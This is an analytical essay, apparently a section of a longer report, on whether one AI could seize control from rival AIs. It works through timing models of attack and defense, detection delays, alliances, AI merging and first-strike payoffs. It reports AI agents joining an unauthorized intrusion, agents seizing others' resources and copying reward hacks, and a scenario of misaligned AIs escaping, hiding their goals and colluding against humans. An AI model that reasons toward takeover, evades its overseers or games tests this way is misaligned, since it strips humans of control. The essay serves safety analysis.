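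Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures in response to OpenAI's, points out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards. That stage can improve ability substantially. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

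Broader measures of ability do show faster progress, but this may have an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. One of its four measures, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, shows no acceleration. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If AI-assisted research were compounding, OpenAI should have sped up again. Anthropic may have sped up later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, which would be an example of diffusion.

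A more direct approach is to measure the skills that AI research requires. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are gaining these skills quickly, but the skills are getting harder to measure. But human researchers could have produced this improvement, so it does not show that AI is speeding up its own development. Lorica notes that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of new training methods, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027.

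Even that burst would not be enough on its own to widen a first mover's lead. If several developers had it within weeks of one another, all of them would speed up and their relative strength might barely change. Evidence of a growing lead would be a developer whose progress keeps accelerating while others with similar computing power fall further behind.

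## Whether rivals respond in time

A lead takes time to grow, and rivals can use that time to respond. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on whether advanced AI will leave one actor in control or several. Their model measures everything in time, so extra computing power or intelligence matters only if it speeds up an attack or a defense.

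### A race between attack and defense

The simplest version has two AIs, a leader and a laggard. Each goes through a takeoff, which starts when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its own goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense. The laggard starts its takeoff later, and this delay is called the lag. An attack is any action that permanently removes the other AI's power unless that AI already has a defense in place.

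If the leader's takeoff begins at time zero, then

earliest attack = takeoff time + attack time

earliest defense = lag + takeoff time + defense time

The leader wins if its attack comes first. Takeoff time appears in both lines, so it cancels, which leaves

attack time < lag + defense time

The length of takeoff cancels out because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs, so a slow takeoff delays the attack and the defense equally. Bostrom had argued that the shape of takeoff matters. In his example, one project leads by six months, and progress is slow for nine months and then very fast for three. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the follower even reaches the fast stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that the shape makes no difference unless it changes the attack time, the defense time or the lag. But it probably would, since a far more intelligent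 leader should be able to plan an attack more quickly.

The rule favors the attacker. The leader wins if defense takes longer than attack, even with no lag. It also wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, even against a rival that could defend itself instantly.

Two examples in the paper treat each time as uncertain and normally distributed. The figures below can be read as days, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation.

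| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |

In the second example, the laggard is ready after 18 days on average and the attack after 30. The leader's 0.3% chance depends on knowing these times very precisely. If all three standard deviations were three times as large, that chance would be about 18%.

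Someone who cannot say how long the lag, the attack and the defense will each take can still rank them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects the lag to last months and the attack and defense only days. This person sees a 90% chance that the lag is the longest of the three and a 2% chance that the defense is the longest. The leader wins in both cases, so this person should give it at least a 92% chance of winning.

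Researchers disagree about whether attack or defense would take longer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking defense would, mainly because research on hacking suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides have invested little. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that rivals only have to block a takeover, which usually takes less time than achieving one. Neither paper has measurements of conflicts between AIs.

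### Surprise in place of a lag

The twenty AIs in the earlier example are equal, so all their lags are zero. If they all began to prepare at the same moment, an attack would have to be quicker than a defense. But the first mover chooses when to begin, and its rivals may have no reason to defend themselves until they notice something. For equal AIs, the time before rivals start to respond can take the place of the lag:

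attack time < time to notice and decide + defense time

The model assumes that the laggard starts its defense as soon as it can. If secrecy delays that defense, an AI can gain a lead in time without a lead in ability. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 3. The attack succeeds if the rivals start defending more than 27 days after it begins, and fails otherwise.

### Nineteen rivals instead of one

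The first mover must defeat every rival to end up in sole control. If it has a 95% chance against each of nineteen rivals and these chances are independent, its chance of beating them all is 0.95 to the power of 19, or about 38%. It would need about a 96% chance against each rival to have an even chance overall, and 99.4% to have a 90% chance overall.

The chances of success against each rival are unlikely to be fully independent. If all nineteen rivals run software with the same flaw, an attack through that flaw works on all of them or none, and the overall chance stays near 95%. If a shared weakness and full independence are equally likely, the overall chance is about 66%. Someone judging a claim about a first strike therefore learns more from how different the rivals' systems are than from how many rivals there are.

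An attacker with more rivals also has to divide its resources among them, which slows each attack. If attack time is inversely proportional to the resources used, an AI that attacks 19 rivals at once needs 19 times as long for each. In the paper's first example, the 6-day attack would take 114 days, but the rivals would have their defenses ready after 63. The leader, which was almost certain to beat one rival, could defeat at most ten of the 19 in time.

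Attacking the rivals one after another would also take 114 days if the attacker gained nothing along the way. But the paper leaves out that captured resources could speed up the next attack. Suppose the first mover takes a time T to capture an equal rival and then adds that rival's whole strength to its own. With twice the strength, it needs only T/2 for the second rival, then T/3 for the third. The whole campaign takes

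T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19) ≈ 3.5T

With a first attack of 6 days, that is about 21 days instead of 114, well within the 63 days that the rivals need.

This result assumes that the first mover loses nothing in the fighting, succeeds every time and can immediately use everything it captures. It also assumes that doubling its strength halves the attack time, which would be false if part of that time is spent waiting, for example for equipment to arrive. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

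| Assumption | Time to capture all nineteen, compared with the first attack |
|---|---|
| All captured strength is usable | 3.5 times |
| Half of it is usable | 5.2 times |
| A tenth of it is usable | 11 times |
| All of it is usable, but half of each attack's original time never shrinks | 11 times |
| None of it is usable | 19 times |

The most doubtful assumption is that the other rivals do nothing while this goes on. A few days' difference in their response can change the outcome. Suppose they notice nothing until the first capture, on day 6, and then all start to build defenses. The first mover needs another 15 days to capture the remaining eighteen. If a defense takes 4 days to build, the first mover captures only one more rival and has a strength of 3 against seventeen prepared rivals. If it takes 10 days, the first mover reaches a strength of 8 against their combined 12. If it takes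 12 days, the first mover is stronger than all of them combined.

### How far rivals trail today

Real developers are not exactly equal, but their leads have usually been short. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

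The nearest rival has the shortest lag, so it leaves the attacker the least time. If that lag is typically seven weeks, the model implies that an attack taking less than seven weeks to plan and carry out would succeed. But the index mostly ranks models that the public can use. A developer could have a much better model in-house, and so could its rivals.

There are more measurements of the lag between closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some come from two government bodies that test AI, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI. The table combines AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* with figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

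| Ability tested | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | about 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows come from different tests, so they do not prove that the gap grew again between July and October. AISI warned that its July result might not last. The open models it tested had caught up with closed models from late 2025 and early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two models brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American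 models.

A lag of the same length also covers more progress than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. At the new pace, a four-month lag covers as much progress as a lag of almost eight months did at the old one.

In the model, an attacker with the best closed AI would beat any victim that relied on open-weight AI if the attack took less than about four months. In practice, the victim could often rent a closed model for its defense. The leading developers have their own closed models, so the months in the table apply less to them than to the cloud companies, chip makers and utilities they depend on.

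### How long people take to notice and act

Intruders often go unnoticed for weeks. In the break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before the victim knew was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median for espionage was 122 days, and one kind of malicious software stayed hidden for nearly 400. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by then they could no longer find out how the intruder had got in.

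Rivals' chances of responding in time depend heavily on whether the first mover hides like an ordinary criminal or like a spy. If an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 3, rivals can stop an attacker they notice after 14 days, as with a criminal, but lose to one they notice after 122, as with a spy. The true delays are probably longer, because these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions. Much of the preparation would also happen on the first mover's own computers, where rivals cannot look. Spies try to leave everything working, but a large seizure of computing power would probably be noticed by customers within hours. The preparation may therefore stay hidden for months, with the seizure itself giving the first clear warning.

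Defenders now get less warning of serious cyberattacks. One criminal group often breaks in and then passes its access to another group, which does the serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Security teams therefore have almost no time to act on a minor alarm before the second group has access.

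The closest case so far to an attack by an AI is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face (2026) reports that the attacking agents got in through a malicious dataset and spread across several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI for sorting security alerts linked the signs and raised the alarm. Other AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would normally take days. This response was much faster than the usual 14 days, which suggests AI can shorten the time to notice an attack as well as the time to prepare one.

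Paganini (2026), summarizing a Reuters report, writes that OpenAI took over a week to notice what its agents had done. By then Hugging Face had contained their intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI. Rivals therefore cannot rely on a warning from the company that runs the first mover, even if that company has no wish to attack anyone.

Repairs take longer than detection. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a fix came out. Releasing the fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Defense time in the model should therefore run until people have installed the fix, which is often long after it is written.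 A critic of open-weight AI quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about institutions, arguing that a hospital cannot adapt in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Even the best-equipped companies can take months to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, announced weaknesses in a form of encryption in December 2026 and gave themselves until the first half of 2027 to move away from it. They would presumably move faster in an emergency, but a defense that takes several months is far slower than any in the paper's examples.

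Governments may take even longer to respond, because they have to agree that there is a threat before they act on it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments about whether China would stop the United States from being the only country with superintelligence. A takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice, but a sudden breakthrough might not. There is also no clear point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack. The United States could add computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify a response. A first mover could take unowned land or sunlight gradually in the same way.

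Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Together these imply a 42% chance that China would see the danger and act effectively against it. These are one researcher's guesses about two countries, but they are a reason not to assume that a government that notices a seizure will stop it.

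### What the timing model leaves out

In the model, an attack succeeds completely if it finishes an hour before the defense and fails completely if it finishes an hour after. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a later version could use a contest function based on the two sides' strengths at the moment of attack. The speed of takeoff would then matter again. If both AIs double their strength once a year, a 30-day lead makes the leader only about 6% stronger than its rival, but if they double it every month, the same lead makes the leader about twice as strong.

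The model also covers only one encounter. An attacker that fails once could try again, and ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a failed attack would warn the rivals and show them what to defend against. The model defines a successful attack as one that permanently removes its victim's power. This leaves out rivals that recover from backups, so the model may overstate how decisive a first strike is.

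Defense is equally permanent in the model. Once an AI completes its defense, it can resist every attack from every side. Real defenders never quite finish, because they have to keep finding and fixing new flaws, and one they miss can undo the rest of their work.

The model leaves out bargaining because, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, the laggard has no reason to make concessions when the leader would still gain from attacking afterwards. They accept that valuable trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement, which would make it more likely that several AIs survive. In other versions of the model, each AI decides whether to attack by weighing the gains against what it would lose if the attack failed.

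The paper also gives every AI the same attack and defense times. If some AIs need human approval for each step and others do not, a weekend's wait for approval could decide a contest that lasts only days.

### Defenses built in advance

The inequality assumes that rivals start their defense only after their own takeoff, or in the case of equals, after they notice the attack. If they start earlier, the head start counts against the attacker:

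attack time < lag + defense time − head start

In the paper's first example, the leader attacks on day 6, but the laggard would not normally be ready until day 63. A head start of more than 57 days would let the laggard be ready first. People can provide this head start before the AI it protects exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend automated systems that find and repair flaws, which would also make it harder for a hostile AI to overpower humans.

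Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. It now advises others to test a capable model and have it ready before an attack, and it has changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. These measures shorten the response without making the systems harder to break into.

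A lag in ability can help defenders if they are the ones ahead. According to AISI, the gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders with access to the best models time to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Anthropic used such a lead when it released Mythos Preview to defenders early.

Preparing early gives rivals no advantage if the first mover gains as much time by starting early too. Automated repairs can remove only the flaws that somebody finds, so a single undiscovered flaw in shared software could still defeat nineteen well-prepared rivals at once. Rivals could survive an attack they had failed to predict if they had people who could cut the power to captured machines by hand, and backups that nobody can alter, kept separate from their main networks. Kutscher recommends such backups because ransomware gangs now try to destroy their victims'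 means of recovery.

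## Whether rivals unite, stand aside or join in

Noticing a seizure in time helps only if enough rivals then act against it. In the earlier example, the first mover has a strength of 7 and each of its nineteen rivals has 1. Any eight rivals together outweigh it, so up to eleven could stand aside. A rival that joins the first mover does more damage than one that stands aside, because it adds a unit to the attack as well as taking one from the defense. If seven join, the first mover's side has 14 units and the remaining twelve rivals have 12.

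Joining could also pay better than resisting. Suppose fighting destroys nothing and the winners divide all 26 units in proportion to their strength.

| What a rival does | Its share of the total afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody fights | 3.8% |
| Defeats the first mover together with the other eighteen | 5.3% |
| Wins on the first mover's side, along with six others | 7.1% |

The first mover can make the best offer, but the offer only works if a rival believes it. A rival has reason to doubt it, because after the victory the first mover would be as strong as its seven allies combined and might turn on them one at a time.

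### Why the others might turn on the leader

The blogger titotal expects AIs with incompatible goals to unite against whichever of them gets close to winning. If the winner would destroy all the others, stopping it becomes each rival's most urgent goal, and they would even help humans do it. titotal compares this to board games in which players gang up on the leader, then on whoever takes the lead next.

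AIs may not know which of them is close to winning, unlike players of a board game, who can see the score. Even if they all know who is strongest, they may not unite against the leader. The second to tenth most powerful countries could probably defeat the most powerful one together, but they do not normally try. Twenty AIs might instead form two or three blocs of similar strength.

Each rival would also prefer the others to take the risk. Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one rival can save the rest by raising the alarm, but would lose a tenth as much by doing so as each would lose if nobody did. If all rivals follow the same strategy, each is indifferent between acting and waiting when there is a one in ten chance that nobody else will act. With two rivals, each acts 90% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1%. With nineteen,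 each acts only 12% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 9%.

Rivals would have less need to form an alliance if many places had strong defenses. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for such defenses in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario in which the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leader's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He says that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors. He suggests that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5, for an 18-fold reduction in total.

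These defenses would not have to be perfect. Buterin argues that an AI that already held a powerful position would be deterred by a high chance that its attack would fail even partly. His argument holds only if the leader does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, and cannot persuade people that they do not need protection. The second condition is the most doubtful when rivals share suppliers and software. Buterin calls his arguments speculative, but concludes that they make it important to spread technology to maintain a balance of power.

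### Why rivals might make a deal

AIs might be able to cooperate in ways that people cannot. Dai (2008) pointed out in *trade or merge?* that two companies that want to work together can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has more trouble getting its staff to serve its interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because AIs could create a new AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

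Merging could remove the incentive to betray an ally, which makes ordinary alliances fragile. In an example by titotal, two AIs each score 50 if they both wait and build up strength. If one strikes while the other waits, it scores 51 and its victim scores 10. If both strike, each scores 20. Striking is better whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 20 instead of 50. A third party could punish betrayal, but titotal notes that only another AI would be strong enough, and that AI would have its own reasons to destroy them both. Two AIs that had handed all their resources to a jointly designed successor would have nothing left to strike with. Before the handover was complete, though, either could sabotage the successor or hold something back.

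Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't. Mergers might therefore exclude the AIs that people control most closely. If those were the AIs most willing to defend others, the defenders would have to rely on ordinary alliances while their opponents acted as one. Current AIs cannot merge in this way. The ability might develop gradually, so for a time rivals could cooperate better than people do but still not fully trust one another.

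*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs whose goals conflict with people's and with one another's could ally against people without merging. They could exchange offers much faster than people could, so they would have many more chances to protect their interests in a deal. If people made an offer to one AI, the AIs would bargain over it among themselves. The essay compares people to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other but meets them far less often than they meet each other.

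A commenter replied that colonial powers fought one another constantly and that local peoples joined one side or the other. Some did much better than others. The commenter thought the Cherokee fared better than the Pequot, and that their choice of allies probably mattered. Another commenter objected that companies often run AI as a service that handles one request and then forgets it, which would leave little opportunity to conspire. The objection is weaker for agents that work for days and keep records.

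### A scenario with rivals a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario of how alliances and bargaining might develop. In it, OpenBrain leads two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by one month. China's DeepCent trails by more than six months but catches up through theft.

OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, secretly has its own goals and expects its makers to find out. It is the most capable AI in the world, but it would have little computing power and no strong allies if it simply escaped. It therefore lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, later called Deep-2, is also misaligned and agrees to cooperate. The two AIs place hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves side by side throughout DeepCent's operations, so each depends on the other and neither can seize power alone.

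The Americans respond by joining forces. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4. The government then moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company, whose AI, Elara-3, actually serves people. But Agent-4 has already escaped from the Chinese company's computers. It publishes copies of itself and offers to help governments that fear American dominance. The United States threatens sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen governments refuse the inspections and use Agent-4 anyway.

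Agent-4 and Deep-2 soon control many weapons, yet they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, much of which depends on turning people against one another. If they wait, Elara-3 will use its greater computing power to pull far ahead. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data center, they watch whether the conflict escalates. The United States limits its response, so Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer Elara-3 a deal.

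The deal divides space among three AIs before any of them has settled it. Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. The two misaligned AIs leave Earth to Elara-3.

The weaker side thus gets three quarters of space. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 care only about how much they get on average, a 10% chance of getting all of space is worth the same to them as a certain tenth, so they should prefer any larger share to war. If Elara-3's side has the other 90% chance of winning, it should accept a quarter of space only if that is worth at least 90% as much to it as the whole, or if war would destroy much of what it wants to protect. Both conditions are plausible for people, who could hardly use up a quarter of space and would suffer most in a war. An AI that cares less about such losses can therefore demand a larger share than its strength alone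 would get it.

Neither side can trust the other to keep the deal once the other is strong enough to win outright. At first, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The AIs then design a new AI, Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the agreement. Several rivals avoid a takeover by creating one AI more powerful than any of them, though they are not entirely sure that it has the goals they tried to give it.

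Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, thought its pace was too fast and its result too optimistic. He suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. But he took the scenario seriously because similar events often happen in the group's exercises. One reader argued that the public and the government would ignore the warning signs. Another wanted versions about real companies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would behave differently. A third asked how control of resources would pass from companies to the AIs themselves.

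The scenario's author was unsure whether such a deal would hold or collapse into war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model. The scenario is useful for examining how rivals might bargain, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed.

### What groups of AI agents do now

Researchers can already measure what happens when present-day AI agents share resources. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, tested whether groups of language models could use a shared resource sustainably. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) went further by giving each agent a different user to serve, and covered 77 scenarios in four settings with up to five models.

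In one setting, 4 to 16 agents share a computing budget that is too small for all their users' jobs. The table gives the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can communicate | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot communicate | 7% | 2% |

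A larger share of agents stood aside in larger groups. With Sonnet 5, the share of communicating agents that ever acted was 66% in groups of four but 10% in groups of sixteen. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. If 25% of nineteen rivals acted, that would be about five rivals, fewer than the eight needed to outweigh a first mover with a strength of 7.

Some agents took control of what others were using. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually did better in runs with this interference than in runs of the same scenario without it, so an agent that seizes a shared resource may be able to claim, sometimes correctly, that everyone is better off.

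Sending a warning was often not enough. In one setting, agents arranged shared meals or trips for a group that included a user with a special request. The agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the request in 94–99% of completed runs, but it had the message in view when it acted in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these cases succeeded, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule.

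*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied why agents in a team neglect problems they would fix if they worked alone. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model, built software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

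Software built by teams of Mythos Preview agents detected a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by a single agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other recent models and at most 5 for two less capable ones. Agents in teams tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it less often than agents working alone. These three behaviors statistically explained 84% of the gap, which supports diffusion of responsibility as the cause.

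But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles, the gap for Mythos Preview was only 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of it. Giving agents a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably help. The best results came from giving one agent authority over safety and writing down what the whole system had to achieve. Rivals worried about a seizure might similarly decide in advance who will investigate a warning and who has the authority to respond.

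Agents may also copy one that breaks the rules. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test was faulty, and they could pass it only by cheating. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

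Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the cheating began to spread, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

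If rivals copied the first mover and seized shared resources just as readily, they would leave less for it, and it cannot outweigh them all if it gets half of the pool or less. But they would be competing with each other for the rest just when they needed to unite.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened outside these experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were all working for the same company on a test of hacking ability, so this is better evidence about agents with a common task than about rivals.

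None of these studies put agents in a contest for survival. The agents had no weapons or factories, and most of their tasks were short. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their teams a common goal and used only Claude models, while Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. An AI that could lose everything might watch its rivals far more closely than an agent booking a trip, and it would have more reason to lie to them. The experiments show that individually capable agents can fail as a group, but they give no reliable estimate of how many powerful rivals would resist a first mover.

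### When rivals think alike

Similar AIs should find it easier to agree, because each can better predict what the others will do. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes an extreme version, in which very capable AIs might all arrive at much the same way of reasoning and then settle on a joint plan without communicating.

But agents that think alike can also interfere with one another. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents chose where to send requests for a shared resource. Each group could complete up to eight jobs. With GPT-5.6-sol, groups averaged 5.1 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The different numbers helped because they spread the choices within each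 group, even though agents across all the groups chose the most popular option about equally often in both cases. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it received.

Similarity among rivals can help or hurt an alliance, depending on how willing they are to join. The table shows the chance that at least eight of nineteen rivals join a defense.

| Chance that each rival joins | If they decide independently | If they all decide alike |
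|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 30% |
| 70% | 99.7% | 70% |

If each rival is reluctant to join a defense, one is more likely to form when they all think alike, because whatever persuades one rival persuades them all. If each is fairly willing, thinking alike adds the risk that none of them joins. A first mover that resembled its rivals could also predict their decision and strike only when it expected them to stand aside.

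Even hundreds of developers could produce AIs that think alike and have the same weaknesses, because companies tend to train their models with similar methods on similar data.

### What the owners might do

The owners of the rival AIs may decide whether those AIs join a defense. A company could refuse to risk its data centers to save a competitor, even if its AI advised it to help. Its managers could also accept an offer from the first mover. In the AI Futures scenario, American leaders give Elara-3 the computing power it needs to catch up, while other governments give Agent-4 access to weapons because they distrust the United States.

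AIs might have good reasons to seek human support. titotal suggests that one AI could report another's plot to gain people's trust and weaken a competitor. A commenter on the case for an alliance against humans expected AIs that partly share human goals to side with people, much as democracies allied in the Second World War. The misaligned AIs might then form their own alliance out of necessity.

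The AI Futures Project scenario gives the human side two advantages. A trustworthy AI is telling the truth when it tries to prove it can be trusted, and people who believe it can give it more resources. But a misaligned AI can act without permission and use methods that would harm people. Which side has the greater advantage depends partly on how quickly people can tell which AI to trust. In the scenario, Agent-4 hides evidence and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts are still unsure about both after testing them.

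People cannot count on being included in any agreement the AIs reach. Hanson has argued that humans could live safely among much more capable machines if the laws that kept peace among the machines also protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. People would have more bargaining power while they still controlled something the AIs needed, such as electricity. titotal notes that cutting off all power would stop every AI at once, and that humans lived without electricity for thousands of years. This would be a desperate measure, and it would fail against AIs that had secured their own supply.

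### Denying the resources in advance

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes making a seizure ineffective before anyone attempts it. People would use AI systems with narrow abilities to design defenses and test them against simulated attacks. They would also gather the physical resources they needed and limit what a future adversary could obtain. More powerful AIs could still make plans, but they would have few means of carrying them out.

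Drexler and Yudkowsky debated whether people could keep highly capable AIs from conspiring. Yudkowsky thought it was arrogant to expect to divide twenty AIs much smarter than their makers if all twenty would gain by cooperating. Drexler replied that a system can perform a task extremely well without being a mind with goals of its own. If he is right, people could build the defenses without relying on AIs that might join forces against them. Another participant doubted there would be time, because less careful researchers might build a more general AI first.

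Drexler's proposal would look much like a seizure, because whoever gathers enough resources to deny them to everyone else becomes the first mover. Rivals may not believe that the purpose is defensive. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and use it to attack. He prefers to "armor the sheep", making many separate targets harder to harm instead of hunting down every attacker. This approach doesn't require everyone to trust one defender, but protecting buildings and computers would not stop an AI from taking unclaimed sunlight or orbits. Rivals would still need to agree on who may use those resources and be able to stop anyone who broke the agreement.

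## Whether striking first would be worth the risk

An AI that could overpower its rivals might still choose not to attack, because it could lose everything if it failed, and even a successful attack might destroy much of what it wanted. Its choice depends on what it expects to gain, what it could lose and what it thinks its rivals are about to do.

### The stakes of winning, failing and waiting

The timing inequality shows when an attack would succeed. In a fuller version of their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the attacker decide whether to try. It puts a value on victory (V), on a failed attack (F) and on not attacking (N). If it thinks its chance of winning is p, it attacks when

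pV + (1 − p)F > N

which is the same as

p > (N − F) ÷ (V − F)

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth much more to an AI than either not attacking or attacking and failing, because only a victorious AI can pursue its goals without interference. They expect not attacking to be somewhat better than failing, because a failed attacker has wasted resources and may face retaliation or lose its trading partners. If failure carried no penalty, failing would be no worse than not attacking, and any chance of winning would justify an attack. They conclude that a leading AI should almost always attack unless the penalty for failure is substantial.

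The table applies the formula to one of the twenty equal AIs. Controlling everything is worth 100, so keeping a one-twentieth share is worth 5.

| Result of a failed attack | Value of failure | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loses a fifth of its share | 4 | 1% |
| Loses its whole share | 0 | 5% |
| Causes a disaster as bad as victory is good | −100 | 53% |
| Causes a disaster ten times worse than that | −1,000 | 91% |

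Destruction is a weak deterrent for an AI that has only a twentieth of the total to lose. If there were two equal AIs, each would have half the total to lose and would need a 50% chance of winning to justify striking first. A stronger deterrent for a small AI is the risk of an outcome it considers much worse than its own destruction, such as a nuclear war that kills the people it works for.

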